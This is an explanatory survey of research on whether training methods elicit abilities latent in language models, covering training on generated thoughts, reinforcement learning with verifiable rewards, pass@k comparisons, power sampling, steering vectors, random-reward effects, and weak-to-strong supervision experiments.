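For the smaller Qwen model, the lead fell from 5.7 points to 3.2. Extra computation during training doesn't seem to explain the lead. In a separate experiment, ordinary pretraining on 35 times as much text, which took about the same computation, raised Qwen's average to 38.0%, compared with 43.4% for training on thoughts. The choice of text mattered less than the method. Across six collections, including academic papers, web pages and worked problems, training on thoughts always raised the average from 34% to between 41% and 44%.

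*Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?* (2026) questions whether this use of reinforcement learning achieves more than supervised fine-tuning on the same text. One of the supervised methods it tested had the lowest accuracy before a final stage of RL on checkable problems and the highest after it. The paper attributes the low initial score to a temporary format mismatch. Benchmark scores taken right after training on thoughts can therefore be a poor guide to which method helped the model most.

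### Writing the thought after the text

These methods have the model generate reasoning before it receives the text that follows. Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, start from the finished text instead. They gave GPT-4o-mini a passage and its preceding context, and prompted it to write the background knowledge and reasoning that could have led to the passage. They then trained TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on math web pages with these generated "thoughts" included. A thought sometimes came before its passage, so that the model learned to generate a thought and then the passage, and sometimes after it, so that the model learned to infer a thought from a text.

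On MATH, a set of competition problems, TinyLlama scored 5.7% after repeated training on the original pages and 11.2% after training on many more fresh pages. Training on paraphrases that included reasoning steps raised its score to 19.4%, and training on the separate thoughts raised it to 25.4%.

GPT-4o-mini is a far more capable model than TinyLlama, so this experiment involves a good deal of teaching as well as elicitation. As a control, Ruan and colleagues mixed the thoughts with unrelated passages, which gives a rough idea of how much the benefit depended on explaining the particular text. TinyLlama then scored 22.4% on MATH. On GSM8K it scored 20.2%, compared with 33.6% when thoughts and passages matched and 5.8% with the repeated pages alone. Most of the benefit on MATH came from having more worked reasoning to learn from, while matching each thought to its passage accounted for about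 half the benefit on GSM8K.

A second experiment relied less on the stronger model. After some initial training on GPT-4o-mini's thoughts, TinyLlama wrote four thoughts of its own for each passage. The researchers chose one at random, with a probability proportional to

w = p(z) p(x | z) / q(z | x).

Here p(z) is how likely the thought was before the model saw the passage, and p(x | z) is how well the thought predicts the passage. The weight is divided by q(z | x), the probability that the model proposes the thought after reading the passage, so a thought that seems natural only in hindsight gets a lower weight. The researchers trained a fresh copy of TinyLlama on the chosen thoughts, used it to write better ones, and repeated this. The method is a version of expectation-maximization, a standard way to fit models with latent variables.

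Accuracy on MATH rose for three rounds, even though every round used the same web pages. Choosing among more candidate thoughts also produced better models. The improvement between rounds came from the model's own thoughts, so it is better evidence of elicitation than the first experiment, although the model had learned from GPT-4o-mini's output what such thoughts look like. Performance on GSM8K declined over the rounds when the researchers tested the model with a few examples in the prompt, but not when they first fine-tuned it on that kind of problem.

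### Whose reasoning is it?

The thought about the train, which adds 85 minutes to 9:40, gave a gain of 2 bits. But the author may have copied the arrival time from a ticket without doing any arithmetic. Both explanations lead to "11:05", so predicting the text can't distinguish them. More generally, different combinations of p(z) and p(x | z) can add up to the same p(x). Even if Ruan and colleagues' procedure worked perfectly, it would find thoughts that are probable under the model, which may not be the ones the author had.

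Mistakes can reveal more about the author's reasoning. If the time in the text had been "10:05", the author would probably have dropped an hour in the addition, because copying from a ticket would rarely produce that error. A longer text contains more such clues, but many lines of thought may still fit it.

A thought might also help prediction only because writing it gives the model more computation. Replacing the thought with meaningless tokens can test this. Zelikman and colleagues cite experiments by Goyal and colleagues in which a "pause" token raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 26.9% to 28.8% and lowered it on GSM8K. Written thoughts did better on both tests, which suggests that their content matters. However, the two studies started from different levels of performance, and Goyal and colleagues had fine-tuned their model on the test tasks. A better comparison would give one model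 its own thoughts, thoughts written for a different text, and filler of the same length.

Varying the length of thoughts can't by itself show whether the benefit comes from more computation or more content, since a longer thought allows both. Hatamizadeh and colleagues found that raising the maximum length from 64 to 2,048 tokens increased the average score from 11.5% to 42.2%, and doubling it again made almost no difference. Two other methods are meant to work without written thoughts. *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025) starts with written thoughts and moves the model in stages back to ordinary next-token prediction. *LoopRPT* (2026) applies a similar reward to models that pass their activations through the same layers several times before producing a token. If such models keep the full benefit, it can't depend on writing out the thought at prediction time.

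Some of the model's thoughts look more like an author's unwritten reasoning than others. In one example from Zelikman and colleagues, a web page was about to explain how to make magnesium nitride. In its thought, the model began to write the chemical equation with magnesium, which helped it predict that the first step was to heat the metal. The page's author could well have had the same equation in mind. In another example, the page was about to call part of a proof the "trickiest for students", and the useful thought was that this part tends to be "more difficult". This thought is closer to a rough version of the next few words than to the reasoning behind them.

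In the examples from Dong and colleagues, the model's reasoning reads like guessing the next word. Given a math lesson that breaks off after "go over some", the model lists "examples", "steps" and "methods" as common continuations, and considers whether the next token might begin with a space. An author would hardly think about the sentence this way. *Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?* likewise found that written reasoning of this type degenerated into completing the local phrase, and that many of the uncertain tokens selected for training required no reasoning at all. A token can be uncertain just because the author had several equally good words to choose from.

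Ruan and colleagues describe GPT-4o-mini's thoughts as "a proxy for human ground-truth thoughts". But they judged those thoughts by how well the trained models predicted text and solved problems, and didn't compare them with a record of what any author was thinking. The other three groups also relied on prediction and test scores. To make the comparison directly, researchers could ask people to speak their thoughts aloud while they write, then give a model only the finished texts. They would need to compare each generated thought with the record from its own author and the record from someone else who wrote about the same subject, because a model that produced only what anyone might think about the subject would match both equally well. Even a clear success would cover only the thoughts that writers can report.

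### Steps the network cannot take silently

These thoughts serve prediction, so their purpose is upstream in Christiano's terms, although their form is downstream because the model writes them out and relies on them. The experiment by Dong and colleagues is close to the test he proposed, but uses single tokens instead of news stories. Direct prediction was much more accurate than written reasoning before training, but 3.5 points less accurate afterwards. This result and the finding that thoughts make little difference on most tokens fit his expectation of a mixed result.

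The reward does little to encourage the model to report its upstream cognition. If a model has silently inferred that a writer is a nurse and fully adjusted its probabilities, writing "the author is a nurse" leaves them unchanged and scores 0 bits. A thought scores well when it adds something the silent prediction lacked, such as an extra step of arithmetic. So the training mainly develops the downstream skill of using reasoning that the model has largely learned from human text or from another model.

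One exception could be a network that holds information its output doesn't fully use, as in the models Balcells and colleagues tested. A written thought might make that information available for the prediction. However, Zelikman and colleagues caution that there is no way to know whether a written thought accurately represents the model's internal processing. A thought that improves the prediction is useful, but the network may have reached its original estimate another way.

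## Does reinforcement learning bring out reasoning the base model already had?

Math problems allow a simpler reward than ordinary text does. The model writes out its reasoning and gets a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, as in the experiment that trained only 13 parameters. For programming problems, the reward depends on whether the code passes automated tests. Researchers call training with these rewards reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Developers have used it to train "thinking" models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before they answer.

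RLVR is a good test of elicitation because the model writes all the reasoning that training reinforces, and the reward contains no worked solutions. In a common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model makes several attempts at each problem. Each attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one attempt in eight is right, it scores +2.65 and each of the others scores −0.38. Training then makes the right attempt's tokens more likely and the other attempts' tokens less likely. If all eight attempts fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

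If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, about 15% of groups of eight attempts contain a right answer, but if the chance is one in a million, only about one group in 125,000 does. RLVR therefore needs a base model that already succeeds occasionally. But the final model may be able to do things the base model couldn't, because each update changes which attempts the model makes next.

### Many attempts at the same problem

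To find out whether a base model could already solve a problem, researchers often use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With a 2% chance per attempt, 100 attempts succeed at least once about 87% of the time.

Which of two models scores higher can depend on k, the number of attempts allowed per problem. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each problem in a test on any given attempt, while a trained model always solves 70% of the problems and never solves the rest. On the first attempt, the trained model leads 70% to 2%. With 256 attempts, the base model solves 99% of the problems and the trained model still solves 70%.

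Success at large k can also be luck. Answers in the AIME, an American high-school math competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer 64% of the time.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them as the number of attempts increased. On the Minerva math benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points with 128 attempts. On the 2024 AIME, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, while its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already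 find, but causes it to lose some of the rarer ones.

To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers removed AIME problems that the base model could occasionally answer without reasoning, then read every successful solution to the hardest of the remaining problems. The base model had solved seven of these. One case was ambiguous, and five of the other six had at least one valid solution. On the hardest GSM8K problems, 24 of the base model's 25 successes included valid reasoning. Results were similar on programming problems, where a guess would hardly ever pass all the tests, although the starting models there had already had some further training. Luck therefore doesn't seem to explain the main result, though the AIME check was very small.

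The overtaking is less consistent in the paper's more detailed results. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B over the course of GRPO training on 2,000 competition problems. MATH500 is a set of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark.

| Training steps | New competition problems, first attempt | Same, 256 attempts | MATH500, first attempt | Same, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
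| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

After 150 steps, the base model led by less than a point at 256 attempts on the new problems, and the trained model was slightly ahead on MATH500. Results with five other RL algorithms were also within about 2 points of the base model. Moderate training more than doubled first-attempt accuracy and hardly reduced the range of problems the model could solve.

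The loss by step 450 is clearer, but it may partly reflect repeated training on a small set. By then the model solved 42.5% of its training problems on the first attempt but only 28.3% of new ones. Making 32 attempts per problem during training instead of 8 slightly improved results at large k.

Yue and colleagues also tested distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger one. The distilled model stayed well ahead of its base model at every k they plotted, as we would expect if it had learned new reasoning from the stronger model.

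### Better sampling without any training

If RLVR mainly favors solutions to which the base model already assigns high probability, better sampling from the base model might achieve similar results. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this by raising the probability of each complete solution to a power α and rescaling, which makes likely solutions much more likely. They call the result the power distribution.

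This differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens one token at a time. Suppose one way of starting a solution has a probability of 40% and leads to a single continuation. Another start has a probability of 60% but splits into two continuations with 30% each. With α = 4, equivalent to a temperature of 0.25, the two methods weigh the starts as follows:

- Low temperature compares 0.4⁴ with 0.6⁴ and chooses the second start 84% of the time.
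- The power distribution compares 0.4⁴ with 0.3⁴ + 0.3⁴ and chooses the first start 61% of the time.

The power distribution thus avoids a start that looks promising only because it leaves many continuations open, each of them unlikely.

Nobody can list every possible solution, so Karan and Du approximate the distribution. The model extends its solution by 192 tokens at a time. After each extension, the program picks a random position and has the model rewrite everything from there on. It keeps the rewrite with a probability that depends on how likely the new and old versions are under the power distribution, corrected for how likely the model is to propose each. It does this ten times before the next extension. The program never checks whether an answer is right. On MATH500, the method generates nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

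The table gives accuracy with a single final answer per problem. HumanEval tests programming, and GPQA consists of difficult multiple-choice science questions. GRPO training used only math problems.

| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power distribution | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
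| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 27.8% | 30.3% | 31.8% | 35.4% |

On MATH500, sampling at low temperature alone achieved 67% of GRPO's gain for one model and 54% for the other, while sampling from the power distribution achieved about 86% for both. With many attempts per problem, power sampling also kept the base model's breadth, while GRPO's results leveled off. Both sampling methods leave the weights unchanged, as prompting does, so their gains come from eliciting abilities the base model already had.

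The other results call for more caution. With ordinary sampling, the two models have identical scores on HumanEval and again on GPQA, which may be a copying error. A third model, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, had already been instruction-tuned, and GRPO raised its MATH500 score only from 40.0% to 40.6%, so beating GRPO there means little.

### Steering a base model through a solution

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked which parts of the reasoning come from training in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They sorted thinking models' sentences into 5 to 15 types according to the models' activations. The types are meant to capture operations such as checking an intermediate result or backtracking. For each type, they trained a vector that makes the base model reason in that way when added to its activations.

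The base model then wrote solutions with the thinking model running alongside it. Wherever the two disagreed about the next token, the program used the thinking model's activations to choose the type of reasoning and added the matching vector to the base model's activations.

Steering the base model this way closed an average of 76% of the accuracy gap between the base and thinking models for four models trained with RL alone. For four distilled models, the published scores show that it closed an average of about 8% of the gap, or 11% if we include a fifth model trained with both distillation and RL. In the RL pairs, the program steered only about 5–12% of tokens. Choosing the type at random reduced the share of the gap closed from about 77% to 20–28% in the two pairs tested, and random vectors made the base model worse.

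Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use operations it already has. Their evidence is strongest for small models and easy problems. On the two harder math tests, steering the base models closed only 49–60% of the gap to the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models trained by RL. The baseline scores may also understate what the base models could do, since the 32-billion-parameter base model scored slightly lower than the 7-billion one on all three tests.

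The thinking model may also contribute more than timing. Venhoff and colleagues argue that a few vectors applied occasionally can't carry enough information to produce correct answers. But choosing among ten types of vector at 60 points in a solution could convey about 200 bits, and an AIME answer needs only 10 bits. Nobody trained the choices to encode answers, but the thinking model may have to notice a mistake to trigger a check at the right moment, and noticing it is part of solving the problem.

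### Gains from random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the result that is hardest to explain as teaching. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which initially scored 49.4% on MATH500, with GRPO for 300 steps. Rewarding correct answers raised its score by 29.1 percentage points. Rewarding only answers that matched a chosen wrong answer raised it by 24.1, and rewarding attempts at random, with a 50% chance each, raised it by 21.4. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the improvement from them had to come from what the model had already learned.

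The effect depended on the model family. Rewarding wrong answers also helped the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, but Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed the same or got worse with uninformative rewards. Shao and colleagues traced part of the difference to Qwen2.5-Math's tendency to write Python code as part of its reasoning, even though it can't run the code. It did so in 65% of its solutions before training and in over 90% afterwards. Solutions with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest.

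This change can't account for the whole gain. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, using code every time would have raised the overall score by 11.5 points to 60.9%, but random rewards raised it by nearly twice as much.

Random rewards can change a model because GRPO treats likely and unlikely tokens differently. It stops rewarding a change once a token's probability has risen or fallen by more than a set proportion, such as 20%. A token with a probability of 10% reaches the upper limit at 12%. A token at 90% can't reach its upper limit of 108%, so the limits can only restrict decreases in its probability. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gains to this bias, which amplifies whatever the model was already likely to do. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise found that training with random rewards mainly changes how spread out the model's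 outputs are.

If so, training with random rewards should have a similar effect to lowering the sampling temperature. Karan and Du found that a low temperature raised the same model's MATH500 score from 49.6% to 69.0%, close to the 70.8% that random rewards produced. The match may be a coincidence, because the two studies may have sampled their baselines differently.

A low baseline can also make elicitation look more impressive than it is. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object that researchers have measured several RL gains, including these, against poor prompts. They argue that a method claimed to improve reasoning should at least beat ordinary prompting with solved examples, which needs no training. Shao and colleagues themselves report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B is so sensitive to wording that even an irrelevant prompt can sometimes raise its initial score considerably. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*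 (2026), a technical report on a newer base model, also describes MATH500 scores that depended on the prompt and generally improved when its solved examples were longer.

Another possibility is that the benchmark problems were in the model's pretraining data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable RL results to this contamination, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that spurious rewards activate memorized answers in Qwen models. The second paper's evidence is partly circular, because it treats any question the model answered correctly only after RL training as leaked.

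Shao and colleagues ran a cleaner test with the 2025 AIME, whose questions are newer than the models' training data. On the 2024 AIME, training with random rewards raised scores by 10.2 points and training with correct rewards by 15.3. On the 2025 exam, correct rewards had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed scores by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Even 4.5 points is little more than one question out of 30. Memorized answers are latent too, but bringing them out doesn't improve reasoning on new problems, so the random-reward gains on older tests can't all be counted as better reasoning.

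The reasoning in all these experiments is mostly of a kind that some authors show in their writing, such as writing out steps, checking results, abandoning failed approaches and explaining programs line by line. In Christiano's terms, this is downstream cognition, and RLVR rewards it when it leads to a right answer. These results therefore provide little evidence about abilities that no author shows in writing, such as estimating a writer's traits from faint clues.

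### Problems the base model never solved

The main evidence that RL can go further comes from longer training. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained with prolonged RL beat their base models across a wide range of k, and that the base models failed on some tasks however many attempts they made. The size of the gains depended strongly on how well the base model did at the task and how long training lasted.

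No number of failures can prove that a model is unable to succeed. A model that fails 256 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to about 1.2%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Raising a rate that low until the model succeeds dependably is still a large change. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that the gains from longer training shrank after thousands of steps, and performance then stagnated or began to decline.

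Invented tasks allow a more direct test, because researchers know which parts a model has learned. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, used functions that transform strings of characters. One function might reverse a string and another might double each letter. The model first learned each function separately. The researchers then used RL to train it to apply one function to the output of another, and the model succeeded on combinations it had not seen. It also handled chains of more than two functions, although training had included none that long.

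The skill transferred to a different task on which the model had never practiced combining steps, as long as it already knew the individual steps. Ordinary next-token training on the same data produced none of these results. According to a summary posted with *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, allowing many attempts narrowed the base model's disadvantage on easy problems but greatly widened it on hard ones. This is the opposite of the pattern Yue and colleagues found.

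*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a conflicting result. Its problems chain together calculations in a finite number system, and in each calculation the model must either evaluate a function or work backwards from its output. RL on problems with three to five parts produced large gains when supervised training had included some two-part problems, but no gains when it had included none, even though the model could do each part on its own. Yuan's model may have occasionally combined functions correctly before RL, which would have given RL correct attempts to reinforce.

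The tasks used in RL training also matter. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained by RL on separate math skills became good at each skill but usually failed on problems that needed two of them together. On problems that called for a different kind of solution, accuracy stayed near zero in most cases. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, but training only on individual skills may not be enough for combined tasks. A model's failure to combine skills it learned separately is therefore weak evidence about what RL on combined tasks can achieve.

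*Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (2026) describes RL on questions about fictional worlds that share no facts with reality. After this training, the models did better on real questions that require combining several facts. Since the RL data contained no real answers to memorize, the improvement must have come from how the models combined facts. They may have already had this skill in a less reliable form before RL.

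Other studies control pretraining itself. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) used synthetic reasoning tasks and found that later training produced real improvements only when pretraining had taught the model the basic operations. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about the need for suitable data. One of its experiments takes a model pretrained on worked arithmetic problems and tests it on problems that need more steps than any it was trained on.

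*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) uses pretraining data generated from a known grammar, so a program can check every step of a solution. Its harder problems require more basic steps than fit into the model's 256-token limit, so the model has to find a shorter method to solve them. A correct solution therefore can't come from just repeating the long method more reliably, although it might still combine shortcuts that the base model occasionally used.

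### Turning rare successes into reliable ones

The two sides may be describing the same change on tasks of different lengths. Suppose a base model gets each step of a problem right half the time, independently of the other steps. It solves a three-step problem in one attempt out of eight, so RLVR with eight attempts per problem finds at least one success about two times in three. It solves a twenty-step problem about once in a million attempts, so even 1,024 attempts would have only about a 0.1% chance of including a success.

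Now suppose that training on short problems raises the reliability of each step to 95%, without adding any new kind of step. The model then solves 86% of three-step problems and 36% of twenty-step ones. Pass@k would show that the base model could already find the answers to the short problems, but on the long ones it would seem to show a new ability.

Under these assumptions, the twenty-step ability was latent too. The base model could reach a solution in about 40 attempts at individual steps if a program checked each one, but it would need about a million attempts at the whole problem if the program checked only the final answer. RLVR usually checks only the final answer, so it would realistically have to start with short problems and work up to long ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that this kind of progression can take a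 model beyond the abilities of its base model.

The steps in real problems aren't independent. If a model always fails at one difficult step, practice on the others won't help. A model may also correct its own mistakes, so long problems can be easier than the calculation predicts. But the calculation fits the evidence better than either extreme. It is consistent with base models catching up on short math problems, with RL extending two-part skills to five parts, and with RL failing when the model never combines the parts.

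It also makes the phrase "already in the base model" less informative. As Yue and colleagues acknowledge, even choosing tokens at random would eventually produce a correct solution. A base model gives some probability to nearly every text, so how often it succeeds matters more than whether it can. Results that depend on a long series of correct steps can exceed anything a person has written, even if every step appears somewhere in human writing. Similarly, the chess models trained on weak players' games outplayed those players when a low temperature removed the players' individual mistakes.

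### Larger models and more reinforcement learning

Most of these experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters and fairly short problems. Shao and colleagues limit their claim about latent reasoning to the amounts of compute common in openly published training, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether a model trained with more RL could eventually overtake its base model. Developers of current frontier systems use much more RL than these studies did. If more RL keeps making each step more reliable, it should help most on long tasks, where the base model's chance of success falls fastest. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a brief run of RL on math draws mostly on existing abilities, but they give little reason to think that a frontier system's base model could in practice have done everything the system does.

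Yue and colleagues suggest that training in which a model acts, sees the result and tries again could give it experience that its pretraining lacked. RL programs have learned Go without human games and surpassed human players, so reinforcement learning is not inherently limited to eliciting abilities a model already has. A language model has far more actions to choose from than a Go program. Its pretraining makes the search manageable by directing it towards sensible text, but also makes it less likely to try methods that such text doesn't contain.

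Base models have also changed. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* describes testing its base model after a "reasoning stage", and reports that two other recent base models can solve difficult problems without examples, though successes may be infrequent. If such a stage includes worked reasoning from other AI systems, RL may later bring out an ability that the base model didn't learn by predicting human-written text.

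## Can a weaker supervisor bring out what a stronger model knows?

Reinforcement learning works well on math and programming because a program can check the answers. On many other tasks, people have to judge the answers. To train chat assistants, developers ask people which of several replies is better and reinforce the kind they prefer. This is reliable only while the judges can tell good output from bad. If a model writes a million lines of code, no reviewer can say with confidence whether the code is safe to run, so nobody can supply correct labels for training the model to judge the code's safety. The model may still have worked out the answer, in which case even flawed labels might bring it out.

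Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this problem by analogy. They replaced the human judge with a small language model and chose tasks with known answers, so that they could measure how well the flawed labels worked. Each experiment compares three models:

- The supervisor is a small pretrained model. The researchers fine-tune it on correct labels, then have it label new examples, which it does with many mistakes.
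- The student is a larger pretrained model that they fine-tune on the supervisor's labels.
- The ceiling is another copy of the larger model, fine-tuned on correct labels.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) is

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak),

where "weak" is the supervisor's accuracy. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the PGR is (70 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.5. A PGR of 0 means that the student is no better than its supervisor, and a negative one means that it is worse.

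A student can beat its supervisor while copying most of its mistakes. Suppose a supervisor answers 60% of a set of yes/no questions correctly, and the student agrees with it on 90% of the questions the supervisor gets right and 60% of those it gets wrong. The student's accuracy is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70, which again gives a PGR of 0.5.

PGR doesn't account for how well the student did before training. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) used a 1-billion-parameter model that averaged 43.1% on five sets of multiple-choice questions to supervise a 13-billion-parameter one. The larger model scored 73.8% with no training, 74.7% after training on the supervisor's labels, and 81.2% after training on correct ones. That gives a PGR of 83%, but the untrained model's score would already give 81%. *Trust Functions* instead measures the gain from the untrained student's score,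 and by that measure the weak labels produced only 12% of the improvement that correct labels did.

### Language tasks, chess puzzles and human preferences

Burns and colleagues used base models from the GPT-4 family, the largest trained with about ten million times as much computation as the smallest. For the language tasks, they converted 22 standard datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment into yes/no questions. In the chess puzzles, the model had to find the best move in a position. In reward modeling, which used data from ChatGPT's training, it had to predict which of several replies people had preferred.

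| Task | PGR from weak labels alone | Most successful addition |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | A confidence loss, which raised the hardest case from about 25% to nearly 80% |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 40% when the two models were close in size | A chain of intermediate models |
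| Reward modeling | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Extra training on the text of the conversations, which added roughly 10 to 20 points |

Students beat their supervisors in nearly every combination of models. On the language tasks, larger students recovered more of the gap. In chess, larger students recovered less of it from the same supervisor, so the researchers tried increasing model size in smaller steps. The smallest model labeled examples for a somewhat larger one, which labeled examples for the next, with two intermediate models before the final student. This helped in chess, but only slightly on the language tasks and not at all in reward modeling.

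The poor result on reward modeling matters most in practice, because developers depend on human judgment at this step. Burns and colleagues improved the result by first training the student to predict the text of the conversations, without showing it which replies people had preferred. This was meant to make the relevant differences stand out more. But some of the replies may have come from people or stronger models, so the student may also have learned something new from the text.

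The confidence loss is a way of letting the student disagree. It replaces the supervisor's label with a mixture,

target = (1 − α) × w + α × s,

where w is the supervisor's probability for "yes" and s is the student's own current answer, rounded to 0 or 1. With α at its usual value of 0.5, suppose that the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 80% but the student leans towards "no". The target is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.4, so the student trains towards a hesitant "no" instead of a fairly confident "yes".

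This reinforces the student's answer whether or not it is right. Lang, Huang and Li (2026) tried it in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, with Qwen-14B as the student and two supervisors. SciQ contains science questions, BoolQ tests reading comprehension, and CosmosQA tests common-sense reasoning about a passage. The table gives accuracies, with the PGR in brackets.

| Supervisor and task | Supervisor | Student, weak labels only | Student, confidence loss | Ceiling |
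|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SciQ | 64.7% | 77.9% (46%) | 82.2% (61%) | 93.4% |
| GPT-2, BoolQ | 64.9% | 65.9% (4%) | 62.2% (−11%) | 89.9% |
| GPT-2, CosmosQA | 67.2% | 72.0% (21%) | 73.4% (27%) | 89.7% |
| Qwen-1.8B, SciQ | 83.8% | 88.1% (45%) | 89.5% (59%) | 93.4% |
| Qwen-1.8B, BoolQ | 78.9% | 80.9% (18%) | 82.5% (33%) | 89.9% |
| Qwen-1.8B, CosmosQA | 79.1% | 81.4% (21%) | 81.3% (21%) | 89.7% |

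On BoolQ, the confidence loss made the student trained on GPT-2's labels worse than GPT-2, but it helped when the labels came from Qwen, the better supervisor. The student apparently needs reasonably good labels before reinforcing its own answers helps. Students with similar PGRs can also differ greatly in accuracy. On SciQ, the confidence loss recovered about 60% of the gap with either supervisor, but the student's error rate was 17.8% with GPT-2's labels and 10.5% with Qwen's.

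Too much training on weak labels can undo the benefit. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, Burns and colleagues often saw the student's accuracy rise and then fall within the first pass through the data. Stopping at the peak would have added about 15 points of PGR on the language tasks, but finding the peak requires correct labels.

They also found that fine-tuning a student on weak labels, despite their errors, can make the right answer easier to read from its activations. On a subset of the language tasks, a probe fitted with correct labels to the base model's activations averaged 72% accuracy. A new probe fitted after the model was fine-tuned on weak labels reached 78%, compared with 82% for full fine-tuning on correct labels. The new probe was also noticeably more accurate than the weakly supervised student's output, which did not make full use of the information in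 the activations.

### Why a student can beat its teacher

A student can beat its supervisor only by disagreeing with it. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025) relate the expected difference between the two models' errors to how far apart their predictions are. They also find that making the student's predictions more decisive can help, as the confidence loss does.

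Disagreement helps if the student fails to copy the supervisor's errors but still learns the correct rule. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, calculate the effect exactly for students that learn by linear methods, such as fitting a new output layer to a frozen network. Suppose a supervisor's answers contain two unrelated errors, one with a squared size of 9 that the student's features can express, and one with a squared size of 16 that they can't. The supervisor's total squared error is 25. A student that fits these answers as closely as its features allow will reproduce only the first error, so its squared error is 9, which is 16 lower than the supervisor's. If its features also can't express part of the correct rule, with squared size A, this advantage shrinks to 16 − A.

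Pretraining could give a language model features that fit the true rule better than they fit the supervisor's mistakes. One result from Burns and colleagues supports this explanation. Larger students agreed with their supervisors' errors less often than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to memorize those errors.

But a student can also beat its supervisor without any pretraining. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) study networks with random features. Under some conditions the student's error shrinks as the square of the teacher's, so cutting the teacher's error tenfold cuts the student's a hundredfold. Under other conditions there is no improvement.

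*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Song and Yun, 2025) analyzes a nonlinear network that learns from a linear one. With plenty of data, the student corrects wrong labels early in training but may lose this advantage later. When data is scarce, its success depends on the amount available. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) considers a student that has the same capacity and training method as its teacher but too few examples to reproduce the teacher exactly.

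None of these students had knowledge from pretraining to bring out, so a positive PGR is not enough to show elicitation. The student may only have filtered out noise, much as a low temperature did for the chess models.

Comparing students at different stages of pretraining gives better evidence. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 154 versions of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B saved during pretraining. They trained each on labels from a 1-billion-parameter supervisor to recognize helpful or harmless replies. The earliest versions, including about the first 15 of Pythia, did not beat the supervisor. Later versions did, and their accuracy then leveled off.

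The students' accuracy closely followed how well a linear probe could read the right answer from the same version of the model before this training, with an R² of about 0.90 for Pythia on harmlessness. This correlation is less surprising because Yao and colleagues trained only a linear output layer on top of the frozen network, so the student could hardly have used information that a linear probe couldn't read. The failure of the early versions is still good evidence that success depended on what the model had learned in pretraining.

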